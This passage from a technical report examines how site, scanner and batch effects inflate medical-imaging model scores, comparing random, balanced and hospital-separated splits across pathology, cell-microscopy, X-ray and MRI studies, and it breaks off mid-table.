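The scores on the external patients give the fairest comparison, because all nine models in a task were tested on the same patients and differences between their scores come from training. Scores on the other folds mix two effects, since both the training patients and the test patients change with the split. On the external patients, the balanced models had the highest average F1 in all three tasks, ahead of the random models by 0.01, 0.06 and 0.05. This is modest evidence that balancing helps a model that will be used at the hospitals that supplied its data.

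The external set can also be used to check the folds. If the score on the other folds is a good estimate of known-source performance, it should be close to the external score. With the balanced split, it was lower than the external score by 0.02 for the kidney, 0.01 for the colon and 0.04 for the rectum. With the random split, it was 0.01 lower for the kidney, 0.03 higher for the colon and 0.03 lower for the rectum. With the separated split, it was 0.02 lower for the kidney, 0.10 lower for the colon and the same for the rectum. On these figures, a balanced split estimates known-source performance about as well as a random one, and the separated split is clearly off only for the colon.

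The stronger argument for balancing is that it guards against an unlucky random split. Fan and colleagues point out that a team using a random split can't know whether it drew a good or a bad one, and may get the worst case by chance, though they called the full worst case unlikely in the preprint. The risk depends on group size. In the kidney task, which had 91 patients in three groups of about 30, the chance that a random fold of 30 patients contains nobody from a given group is about one in four million. For a rare group of three patients, the chance is 30%. Balancing therefore mainly prevents rare scanners and small sites from being left out of a fold.

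Their experiment doesn't measure the value of this protection, because they made only one random split per task. They cite the smaller standard deviation of the balanced models, 0.11 against 0.21 for the colon, as a sign of robustness, but those figures describe how much F1 varies between test slides. Measuring how much it varies between random splits would take many random splits.

These results don't show much about how a model would perform at a new hospital, because every test hospital had also supplied development data. Even with the separated folds, patients from one hospital could be in different folds, because Fan and colleagues built the folds from image measurements rather than hospital names. The score of 0.54 came from training a model on one visual cluster and testing it on another. Performance could be much better at a new hospital with a familiar stain, or worse at one with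 an unfamiliar scanner. Preserved-site cross-validation comes closer to measuring performance at a new hospital.

### The same comparison with 51 laboratory batches

A laboratory can largely rule out differences in case mix by running the same experiment many times. *RxRx1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023) describes 125,510 microscope images of human cells that the drug-discovery company Recursion made in 51 batches, at least a week apart. In each batch, staff treated cells with the same 1,138 short RNA molecules, most of which switch off a particular gene. The task is to identify the treatment from the image. There are 1,139 possible answers, including no treatment, so guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

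Every batch contains essentially the same treatments, so knowing the batch doesn't help predict the treatment. The shortcut in the two-hospital example, where the hospital predicted the disease, can't arise here. This leaves the effect of unfamiliar-looking images.

Sypetkowski and colleagues defined two splits with training and test sets of roughly equal size. The batch-separated split trains on 33 batches and tests on the other 18. The batch-stratified split, called batch-balanced in this report, puts images from all 51 batches in both sets.

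| Method | Batch-separated accuracy | Batch-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.1% | 91.1% |
| Gradient reversal | 71.2% | 89.1% |
| AdaBN | 87.1% | 91.1% |

The standard network made nearly three times as many errors on unseen batches as on familiar ones (24.9% against 8.9%). The training sets were about the same size, so a shortage of images can't explain the difference. The score on familiar batches may be inflated, because a treatment normally fills one well per batch and each well gives two images. A split balanced by treatment and batch may therefore put one image of a well in the training set and the other in the test set, as an image-level split can.

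A second comparison comes from *WILDS*, which includes a version of the same dataset with three of the six colour channels. A network trained on a mix that included images from the test batches had an accuracy of 39.8% on those batches, and one trained without them had 29.9%. Both were tested on images from the same batches, so harder test batches can't be the reason for the gap.

AdaBN, the method that closed most of the gap, changes how the network rescales its internal features. Networks of this kind subtract an average from each feature and divide by its standard deviation, normally using values stored from training when they process test images. AdaBN instead calculates these values from the batch that the test images belong to, even if that batch was not in the training data. It needs no labels, but it does need enough images from a new batch before it can process any of them properly.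 A laboratory that images whole plates has enough, unlike a hospital with one patient waiting.

Gradient reversal trains the network so that its internal features don't reveal which batch an image came from. A classifier identified the batch 1.8% of the time, about the rate of guessing, compared with 59.2% for the standard network. Accuracy on unseen batches still fell by four points, so removing the traces of known batches is evidently not enough to make a network work well on new ones.

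The number of training batches probably matters as well. Accuracy on unseen batches was 84.2% for the cell type with 16 training batches and 26.1% for the one with three. When Sypetkowski and colleagues cut each cell type to three training batches, accuracy fell to 39.5% for the first and 2.8% for the second. Batch count alone doesn't explain these differences, because the smaller training sets also had fewer images and the second cell type was harder even with the same number of training batches.

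Image preparation changed the score with batches separated nearly as much as the choice of split did. Standardising images with averages from the whole dataset gave 60.8%, and standardising each image by its own average gave 75.1%. Any figure for how much the score drops when batches are separated therefore applies only to the pipeline that produced it.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap a little further. Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*, imitate a difficult new batch during training by shifting the network's internal features in whichever way most worsens its predictions. On the unseen batches of the full dataset, this raised accuracy from 70.3% for a standard network to 74.6%. AdaBN alone gave 86.0%, and the two methods together gave 87.0%.

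Their results on the cut-down version also show why the gap between two splits is a poor measure of a model's quality. The standard network scored 34.1% on familiar batches and 28.7% on unseen ones, a gap of 5.4 points. The new method scored 51.5% and 39.6%, a gap of 11.9 points. The gap more than doubled, and the new method was better on both. (The familiar-batch test uses one image from each training well, so this gap too includes whatever the network gained from the well's other image.)

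RxRx1 shows clearly that batch effects alone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, but it doesn't measure their size in clinical images. One company ran all 51 batches with a single design, and choosing among more than a thousand subtle changes in cell shape leaves much more room for error than most diagnostic questions do.

### Balancing patients who have several scans

Clustering can balance other things besides stain and scanner. *Beyond Random Partitioning* (Liu, Ottesen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 149 patients at one centre, each with a series of brain MRI scans. Some patients had three scans and others eight or more, and the time between the first and last scan varied widely.

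Liu and colleagues described each patient by six numbers: the lowest, highest and average brightness of the first scan, the standard deviation of its brightness, the length of follow-up and the number of scans. They put the six on a common scale, ran k-means with different numbers of clusters and chose four, because more clusters would not have made the groups much tighter. The clusters held 41, 56, 33 and 19 patients. They then sampled from each cluster to fill a training set of 105 patients and validation and test sets of 22 each.

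With a random split, the average peak brightness was 1.40 in the training set and 1.88 in both smaller sets, about 34% higher. With the clustered split, the three averages were within 2.1% of each other. This random split was unusually unbalanced. Given how much peak brightness varies between patients, a difference that large between the 105 training patients and the other 44 should occur in about one in a thousand random splits. The average for a typical random test set of 22 patients would be within about 0.2 of the training average.

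The clustered split didn't improve the match on follow-up time in that example, where average follow-up differed between the sets by up to 0.94 hours under the random split and up to 0.99 hours under the clustered one. Its advantage was more consistent in repeated trials. Over ten random seeds, with several split sizes and five-fold cross-validation, the clustered splits had a median brightness error below 0.04 and a median timing error below half an hour. Random splits had brightness errors as high as 0.45 and timing errors of more than 4.5 hours, though these are worst cases, not medians.

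Liu and colleagues argue that the clustering does not leak outcomes, because it uses no diagnoses or other labels. That seems right, but the clustering makes the test set resemble the training set more closely than next year's patients are likely to. The test set therefore lacks some of the variation that a hospital would meet in practice.

It is also doubtful whether the method balances batch effects at all, because the patients came from one centre and Liu and colleagues attribute the highest brightness values to contrast-filled blood vessels and diseased tissue, which are differences between patients. They trained no model on either split. In their view, whether better-matched sets lead to better models or more accurate scores is an open question, and the answer varies by dataset, depending on whether the imbalance between the sets or the difficulty of individual cases affects the score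 more.

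## How much do scores on tissue slides fall when test hospitals are unseen?

Scores fall modestly on average, but the fall varies widely between the features being predicted. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours from slides of six cancers. They split patients once without regard to hospital and once with all of each hospital's patients on the same side of the split. AUROC was 0.069 lower on average when the test hospitals were unseen. It hardly changed for some features, but for patients' ancestry in breast cancer it fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about what guessing would give.

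The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slides from 24 tumour types, with clinical and genetic records for the same patients. Few other public collections combine all of this, so a large share of pathology models have been trained or tested on it.

### Recognising the hospital from a slide

Before comparing splits, Howard and colleagues checked whether a network can tell which hospital sent a slide. They trained one network per cancer type, with slides from every hospital in both the training and test data. The AUROC for picking out one hospital's slides from all the others, averaged over hospitals, ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear-cell kidney cancer. A network given only clinical details, such as age, stage and tumour subtype, averaged 0.623 on the same task. The differences in case mix that TCGA records therefore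 explain little of how well the networks identified hospitals from slides.

Models could still recognise the hospital after stain normalisation. Howard and colleagues tried several methods, including turning the slides grey, and the average AUROC for recognising the hospital stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. This may be because normalisation evened out some simple colour statistics, such as the average amount of red, but had little effect on measures of texture, which describe how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels. Tumours also differ from healthy tissue in texture, so forcing it to match across hospitals could remove signs of disease too.

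A network's output can reveal which hospital a slide came from even if the network was not trained to identify hospitals. Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other trained to recognise types of cancer in TCGA slides. They trained a small classifier on each network's output to identify the hospital. For the 24 institutions that supplied most of the slides, the classifier was right 70% of the time with the photograph network and 86% with the cancer network.

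Some of the cancer network's advantage in identifying hospitals may arise because 57 of the 141 institutions sent slides of only one cancer type, so knowing the cancer narrows down the hospital. But the network also did better within each cancer type, by 14 percentage points on average, so learning to classify cancers on TCGA seems to have made it more sensitive to hospitals.

### Is it the stain or the patients?

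Howard and colleagues created an artificial hospital to test whether a stain difference alone could produce scores this high. They used breast cancer slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, to keep real technical differences small. They picked 23 of the 69 patients as the "target" group and trained networks to distinguish those patients' slides from the slides of the other 46.

They varied the target group biologically by changing its share of tumours without oestrogen receptors, which look different under the microscope, from 0% to 100%. The other 46 patients all had receptor-positive tumours. They also varied the target group technically by raising the hue, saturation and brightness of between 0% and 100% of its slides by up to 5%.

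Without the colour change, the networks identified the target group more easily when more of its tumours lacked the receptor. This relationship disappeared as more slides had the colour change, because colour alone was enough to identify the group. When every target slide had the change, AUROC was 1.00, and the most effective normalisation, a greyscale method, lowered it only to 0.934. These figures are similar to those for real hospitals, so Howard and colleagues consider stain a main reason networks can recognise a hospital.

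The simulation shows that a small, consistent colour shift is enough to identify a hospital. It can't show that networks identify real hospitals by colour, because compression, scanner sharpness and tissue preparation also differ between them. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether networks detect compression, which other researchers have found strongly affects TCGA models.

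### Putting each hospital in one fold

If preserved-site cross-validation assigned whole hospitals to folds at random, one fold could end up with most of the positive cases. Howard and colleagues instead use optimisation to find the assignment that spreads the labels most evenly across folds.

Let m(s,c) be 1 if hospital s goes into fold c and 0 if it doesn't. Let n(s,f) be the number of patients at hospital s with label f, N(f) the total number with that label, and k the number of folds. The method chooses the m values that minimise

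error = Σ over labels f and folds c of [ Σₛ m(s,c) × n(s,f) − N(f)/k ]²

subject to Σ over folds c of m(s,c) = 1 for every hospital, which means that each hospital goes into exactly one fold. The inner sum counts the patients with label f in fold c, and N(f)/k is the number that an even division would put there. Squaring the difference makes one large imbalance cost more than several small ones.

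Here is a constructed example with five hospitals.

| Hospital | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| B | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| C | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| D | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| E | 8 | 32 | 20% |

There are 60 positive and 120 negative patients, so with three folds each one should hold 20 positives and 40 negatives. Three of the possible groupings are:

| Grouping | Positives per fold | Negatives per fold | Error |
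|---|---|---|---|
| A / B + C / D + E | 20, 20, 20 | 40, 40, 40 | 0 |
| A / B + E / C + D | 20, 23, 17 | 40, 47, 33 | 116 |
| A / B + D / C + E | 20, 27, 13 | 40, 23, 57 | 676 |

The grouping in the top row is perfect. In the bottom row, more than half the patients in one fold are positive and fewer than a fifth are in another. In the middle row, about a third of the patients in every fold are positive, but the error isn't zero because the formula compares numbers of patients, not percentages. It therefore also penalises folds of unequal size, and these have 60, 70 and 50 patients.

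Even the perfect grouping puts hospitals B and C in the same fold, although their rates are very different. This does no harm, because a network tested on that fold has trained on neither hospital and so can't have learned to associate B's colours with a positive label.

There are only 25 ways to divide five hospitals into three folds, so a computer can try them all. With thirty hospitals there are about 34 trillion ways, so Howard and colleagues used IBM's optimisation program CPLEX to find the best one. Many teams use a quicker routine from the scikit-learn software library, which places groups one at a time and gives results that depend on a random seed. Because of this, *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (2026), a study of gene activity in TCGA, repeated the whole cross-validation with four more assignments of hospitals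 to folds.

Some data can't be balanced by any method. If hospital A in the example had 150 patients instead of 60, the fold containing A would have at least 150, when an even share is 90. Of the 58 outcomes in TCGA, Howard and colleagues could balance 32 (55%) perfectly. Seven (12%) were off by more than ten patients in at least one fold. All seven were in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals contributed. For one of them, a DNA-repair defect called microsatellite instability, a single organisation supplied most of the patients whose status was known, and one fold held more than three quarters of the data.

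Each two-character source code in TCGA identifies both an institution and a cancer type, so a hospital that sent two kinds of tumour has two codes. Grouping slides by code works within one cancer type, but a team that pools several cancers has to match the codes to institutions by name. Dehkharghanian and colleagues found the same institution listed under different names, such as Emory University with and without its cancer institute.

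### Which scores fell

Howard and colleagues then trained the same network design under both kinds of three-fold cross-validation. In the standard version, they split patients randomly into folds with balanced labels, without regard to hospital.

Under standard cross-validation, 56 of the 58 features were predictable (AUROC significantly above 0.5). When all of a hospital's slides were kept in either the training or the test data, 51 of the 56 had a lower AUROC, and 20 were no longer distinguishable from guessing. Across all 58 features, the change in AUROC ranged from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. The figures below are for some of the features with a clear fall.

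| Feature | Cancer | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry | Lung, squamous | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung, squamous | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Three years without progression | Lung, squamous | 0.589 | 0.485 |
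| Mucinous tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Scores mostly held up for features that a pathologist can see or that change how the tissue looks. They did not differ between the splits for HER2 status in breast cancer or tumour grade in head and neck cancer. They fell only slightly for oestrogen and progesterone receptor status, the distinction between lobular and ductal breast cancer, and grade in kidney cancer. Scores for several mutations also held up, including TP53 in breast, lung, and head and neck cancer.

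The contrast makes sense given how the labels vary between hospitals. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides to TCGA whose patients were mostly of African ancestry, so its stain is a strong clue to ancestry within that dataset. BRCA mutations were only weakly related to hospital, and the network could still predict them when no hospital had slides in both the training and test sets.

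But uneven labels alone don't make a score fall far. Oestrogen receptor status, HER2 status and TP53 mutations also differed significantly between the hospitals that sent breast cancer slides, yet the scores for them barely changed, because the tissue was a better guide to these labels than the stain. The large falls came where a label varied by hospital and the slides showed little or no other sign of it.

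UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* gives the example of one hospital that treats mostly affluent patients with good access to care and another that treats a poorer population. Survival will differ between the two for reasons unrelated to the slides, and a network can predict some of that difference by recognising each hospital's stain.

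Separating hospitals doesn't always break the link either. Models predicting ancestry from colorectal slides still had an AUROC of 0.795 when hospitals were separated. That could reflect a real difference in the tissue, but hospitals with similar patients might also use similar stains or scanners, which would let the shortcut carry over from the training hospitals to the test hospital.

The count of 20 lost features is uncertain. Some of the mutations are rare, and Howard and colleagues point out that their scores may have changed by chance. With only a handful of positive patients, an AUROC of 0.404, worse than guessing, can easily arise by luck. The team also chose a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall, after seeing that scores rarely rose. This makes the p-values somewhat too low. The average fall of 0.069 doesn't depend on any of this.

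Stain normalisation reduced the share of predictable features that became undetectable when no hospital's slides were divided between training and test data. That share was 35.7% without normalisation, 26.8% with the Reinhard method and 17.5% with the Macenko method. Even with normalisation, most features scored lower than under the mixed split.

Tests on separate collections follow a similar pattern. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compares scores on the developers' own patients with scores on outside cohorts. AUROC for detecting EGFR mutations was 0.139 lower on TCGA patients (95% interval 0.043 to 0.240). AUROC for distinguishing the main subtypes of lung cancer, which pathologists routinely do by eye, was 0.022 higher, with an interval that included zero.

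A network can score well at new hospitals without detecting the feature it is meant to predict. In the Howard study, scores for predicting BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer held up at unseen hospitals. But these mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a March 2026 summary of research on more than 8,000 patients. A network can learn to detect the instability and report it as a BRAF mutation. That would work at any hospital where the two occur together, so a split by hospital wouldn't reveal the problem. The Warwick team found it by testing within subgroups, such as only the patients with the instability, where accuracy fell substantially.

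### Ancestry errors at one hospital

Howard and colleagues examined how the shortcut affects predictions for individual patients, using the University of Chicago's breast cancer slides. These came from 20 patients, 17 of African and three of European ancestry. A network that has learned to associate Chicago's stain with African ancestry should wrongly assign that ancestry to the other three.

The network wrongly predicted African ancestry significantly more often when it had trained on other Chicago patients than when it had trained on none. The direction of this difference fits the explanation, but its size is uncertain because the errors come from the tissue of only three people, and the significance test treated 2,206 image tiles as if they were independent.

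A network that infers ancestry from a slide's staining could also repeat existing inequalities in care. Women of African ancestry with breast cancer have worse outcomes, which stage and receptor status don't fully explain, and a model that uses the hospital to predict survival would reproduce that difference. Howard and colleagues warn that a model can keep such a bias even if it passes a test on outside data. When outcomes differ a lot between hospitals, they recommend testing the model at individual hospitals before it is used.

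Howard and colleagues caution that keeping each hospital's patients in a single fold can hide a real link between tissue and label if the link exists at only one hospital. Suppose that one referral centre treats all the patients with a rare tumour subtype. When that centre is in the test fold, the network has had no examples of the subtype to train on, and when the centre is in the training folds, no test patient has the subtype. A reader might conclude from the score that the slides contain no sign of the subtype, even if any pathologist could recognise it. A low score under preserved-site cross-validation can therefore mean either that the earlier score came from a shortcut or that the training hospitals lacked the examples the network needed.

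### Do pathology foundation models remove the problem?

Howard and colleagues adapted a network trained on ordinary photographs to slides. Developers now more often use a pathology foundation model, a large image encoder trained on thousands or even millions of slides, mostly without labels. The encoder turns each patch of tissue into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a small classifier on those features for each task. Because the encoder was trained on slides from so many laboratories, one might expect its features to be unaffected by the differences between them.

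They don't. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine encoders on lung cancer slides from five TCGA contributors. A simple linear classifier named the right contributor more than 90% of the time for most of the encoders, when guessing would give about 20%. With lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals it was almost perfect. After stain normalisation the figures were still above 80% and 97% for most encoders. The newer encoders, which do better on medical tasks, generally carried the stronger hospital signatures. (When the team deliberately tied tumour to one hospital in the training data, classifiers built on every encoder suffered.)

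An encoder can carry information about the hospital that a classifier never uses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index, which compares how often a patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the feature space share its cancer type with how often they share its hospital. A value above one means that cancer type matters more. Virchow2 was the only encoder to score above one.

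A larger comparison followed in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, it tested 20 encoders on about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. Classifiers could identify the hospital of origin with 88% to 98% accuracy, and every encoder had robustness weaknesses. Larger encoders trained on more varied slides did best, along with those trained on both images and text reports. Correcting the features afterwards reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it.

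Developers now aim to improve their encoders' results on PathoROB, the benchmark from that study. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training of ten encoders to make them less sensitive to the centre. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), such training raised the robustness index of every encoder, by between 0.048 and 0.366. On TCGA, however, patches of the same class were slightly less close together in the feature space than before. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, kept the encoder unchanged and trained an add-on layer to hide which hospital the data came from. Accuracy on disease stayed the same or improved, particularly on data from outside the training domain.

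### Three splits of the same lymph-node slides

A high robustness index describes the features, not how far a score would fall at a new hospital. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) measured the fall directly in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, as an addition to their main study of liver MRI. They used 25,853 patches from 80 CAMELYON17 lymph-node slides, taken from 51 patients at four hospitals. About 11% of the patches contained tumour.

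They compared three unaltered encoders: DINOv2, a general encoder trained on ordinary images, and Phikon and Phikon-v2, both trained on tissue slides. They trained the same classifier, an untuned logistic regression, on each encoder's features to separate tumour from normal tissue. The table gives the classifier's AUROC under three splits, followed by leave-one-source-out scores after two kinds of harmonisation.

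| Protocol | DINOv2 | Phikon | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches split at random | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Patients kept whole, hospitals mixed | 0.849 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| Each hospital left out in turn | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| Left out, features standardised within hospital | 0.872 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
| Left out, ComBat | 0.876 | 0.933 | 0.921 |

For DINOv2, almost all the inflation came from having the same patients in the training and test sets. Keeping each patient's patches in one set cut the AUROC by 0.149. Leaving out entire hospitals gave an AUROC 0.028 higher than that, perhaps because pooling patches from different hospitals in one test fold can lower AUROC. With 51 patients, the 0.028 difference could also be due to chance.

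Scores fell much less for the two pathology encoders. For Phikon, separating patients lowered the score by 0.010, and separating hospitals lowered it by another 0.013. For Phikon-v2, the drops were 0.015 and 0.028. These drops were small even though the same kind of classifier could recognise the hospital from either encoder's features with an AUROC of 0.999.

The pathology encoders were also more sensitive to the individual slide. For about nine in ten patches, the nearest neighbour in the feature space came from the same slide, compared with five in ten for DINOv2. Pritha and colleagues found a better explanation in how the encoders represent tumour. They calculated the average difference between the tumour and normal patches of one slide, then used it to rank the patches of another patient. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.842 for Phikon, 0.791 for Phikon-v2 and 0.608 for DINOv2. The pathology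 encoders represent tumour similarly across patients, so a classifier trained on some patients works on others even though the features also carry information about the slide.

The Camelyon17-WILDS scores fell much further at unseen hospitals than the TCGA scores, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the Camelyon17-WILDS scores measure accuracy at a fixed cut-off, not AUROC, and start from an image-level split. The TCGA results would suggest that scores for distinguishing tumour from normal tissue should hold up at unseen hospitals.

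### Removing the hospital didn't help

Standardising the features within each hospital, so that every feature had the same average and spread everywhere, left the simple classifier no better at identifying the hospital than a classifier with no features. But scores at unseen hospitals stayed flat for DINOv2 and fell for the other two encoders, by 0.048 for Phikon and 0.032 for Phikon-v2. ComBat gave nearly the same results.

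With a linear classifier, subtracting a hospital's average feature values from its patches shifts all their scores by the same amount, so it can't change how the classifier ranks that hospital's patches. The loss in performance must come from rescaling the features or from what the classifier learned on harmonised training data. Either could cause it if hospitals have different shares of tumour patches. A feature that separates tumour from normal tissue well will vary more at a hospital with plenty of both, so standardising shrinks it more there.

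A milder correction gave small gains in another study. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, collected 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals and left out each hospital in turn. Subtracting each hospital's average features, without rescaling them, raised mean AUROC from 0.827 to 0.836 for a standard model that weights patches by importance, and from 0.843 to 0.851 for a simpler model that keeps only the strongest value of each feature. The correction needs no labels, and ten slides from a new hospital were enough to set it up.

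Differences between the Korean hospitals were several times larger than these gains. The standard model had an AUROC of 0.791 at one hospital and 0.873 at another. It scored lowest at the largest hospital, which had more than half of all the slides, so a larger hospital's slides are not necessarily easier to classify.

### Benchmarks that share patients and hospitals

Published studies don't split data by hospital consistently. *Morphological Prototyping for Unsupervised Slide Representation Learning in Computational Pathology* (2024) predicts survival on six TCGA cancers with folds that take the hospital into account, and tests two of the models on outside collections. *MambaMIL+* (2025), which also uses TCGA, describes splitting by patient to prevent leakage. A patient-level split keeps the same patient from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the Howard results show that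 it can still produce mutation or survival scores well above those at a new hospital.

The overlap is greater for vision-language models, which answer written questions about a slide. Developers train them on large sets of slides paired with text, then test them on other teams' benchmarks, which they often describe as unfamiliar data. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* compares the patient and hospital codes in the training sets and benchmarks. Many of these draw on TCGA, so the same patients appear in both.

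One large training set, WSI-Bench, contains every patient in the test set of the WSI-VQA benchmark, 92.3% of those in SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, and 83.1% of those in its own test set. For PathGen-1.6M, the other large training set in the audit, the lowest patient overlap was 70.8%. Hospitals overlap even more than patients. The training and test sets of WSI-VQA share no patients, but every test patient comes from a hospital that also supplied training data. One training set shares no patients with the four benchmarks but still includes about 10% to 11% of the hospitals in three of them.

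The features from these models' encoders contain information about which hospital and patient a slide came from. A linear classifier using these features predicted the hospital with an AUROC of 0.955 for one slide encoder, CONCH, and 0.980 for another, TITAN. It also matched slides to individual patients with 14.0% accuracy for CONCH and 20.3% for TITAN, which is 45 and 65 times the rate of guessing.

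How much this inflates the benchmark scores is much less certain. The audit tested one published model, WSI-LLaVA, on patients who overlapped with its training data and on patients who didn't. The model was 3.4 to 7.5 percentage points more accurate on the overlapping patients in all four subsets of the data. However, the non-overlapping groups had between 14 and 58 cases, and each gap is smaller than its standard error. The subsets also share cases (one cancer type appears both alone and in a pooled group), so the four gaps aren't independent evidence. And because the non-overlapping cases share neither patients nor hospitals with the training data, the comparison can't separate the effect of a familiar hospital from that of a familiar patient.

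Published scores for different models don't settle the question either. The audit emphasises that the highest accuracies tend to come from models with heavy overlap, such as one that scored 89.6% on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA with 92.3% of the benchmark's patients in its training data. But SlideChat reached 81.2% on that benchmark with no patient overlap, and PathGen-LLaVA only 46.5% with 94.3% overlap, so training method and model design clearly matter too. A benchmark built from hospitals that none of the training sets include would give a cleaner measurement, but TCGA can't supply one because existing training sets draw on so many of its contributors.

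## How much do scores on X-rays, CT and MRI fall when test scanners or hospitals are unseen?

Scores for chest X-ray and liver MRI models have fallen by about 0.05 to 0.16, on a 0-to-1 scale, when researchers tested the models on images from an unfamiliar hospital or scanner. The fall can be far larger when the source of an image predicts its label. It almost disappeared in a CT experiment in which every scanner imaged the same artificial liver.

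### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In the first well-known case in chest X-rays, a pneumonia network by Zech and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.931 on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of that drop came from pooling two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. The team avoided this problem by also training a separate network on each hospital's X-rays. All the networks had the same design, and the team split the data by patient into training (70%), tuning (10%) and test (20%) sets.

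| Trained on | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH network scored 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower at the NIH than at Mount Sinai. Those comparisons change the patients as well as the hospital. Each column of the table compares the two networks on the same test patients. On NIH patients, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.033 below the NIH network, and on Mount Sinai patients, the NIH network scored 0.107 below the Mount Sinai network. The average drop is 0.07 in both kinds of comparison.

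Differences in labelling and patients, rather than image quality, may explain some of that 0.07. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the NIH's. Most Mount Sinai images were also portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

At Indiana, neither network trained at a single hospital did clearly worse than at its own hospital, but the test was small and could easily have missed a real fall. The network trained on both hospitals did best, but the intervals overlap a lot, so this is only a hint that more varied training data helped.

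Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of test images from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. The metal markers that radiographers place in a corner of the frame helped, but weren't necessary. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

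Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department is also a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, and splitting by hospital does not remove it.

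### Four collections with equal disease rates

Calle, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of nested cross-validation, automated hyperparameter optimization, high-performance computing*, equalized disease rates across four public chest X-ray collections (the NIH's ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest) before they compared splits. They drew 620 images labelled as showing an enlarged heart and 620 labelled as showing nothing abnormal from each collection, so knowing which collection an image came from does not help predict its label.

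They divided the 4,960 images into four folds in three ways: at random by image, by patient, and with each collection as its own fold. In every round, an automatic search chose the network and its training settings using only the training folds. Under the collection split, the choice also depended on how well candidate models did on a collection they hadn't trained on.

| Split | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between folds |
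|---|---|---|
| By image | 0.811 | 0.008 |
| By patient | 0.809 | 0.009 |
| By collection | 0.750 | 0.061 |

The results of the image and patient splits agree because the average patient had only 1.06 images, so few patients could have images in both the training and test sets. The same team also used scans of ten kidneys made with optical coherence tomography, a light-based technique, with 1,800 images per kidney. Accuracy on these scans was 1.00 under an image-level split and 0.84 when all images from a kidney stayed in one fold.

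Splitting the X-rays by collection lowered the score by 0.059. The training sets in all three splits had about the same number of images, so a smaller training set can't be the cause. The drop could come from unfamiliar images, from training on three collections instead of four, or from differences in how each collection was labeled.

The estimate is imprecise. Accuracy was 0.79 and 0.82 on two of the four collections and averaged about 0.70 on the other two, so a team that held out just one collection could have found no fall, or a fall of more than 0.10. The 95% interval for the collection split, 0.67 to 0.84, includes the score from the other splits. Calle and colleagues' test for any difference between the three splits gave p = 0.067, but it had little power with four folds per split.

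I'm wary of Calle and colleagues' claim that accuracy on new but similar clinical data should typically fall within about 3 percentage points of the average. That figure is the uncertainty of the average over four collections. Individual collections varied by twice as much, and that variation is more relevant to a single hospital deploying the model.

### Liver fibrosis on three scanners

Pritha and colleagues tested models that grade fibrosis, the scarring of the liver, on 460 MRI examinations. Each examination has a stage from S1 (mildest) to S4 (cirrhosis), and the models predict whether the fibrosis is substantial (S2 or higher) and whether it is cirrhosis. The three scanners were used on quite different patients.

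| Scanner | Machine | Examinations | Stage S1 | Cirrhosis (S4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Philips, 3 T | 157 | 35% | 38% |
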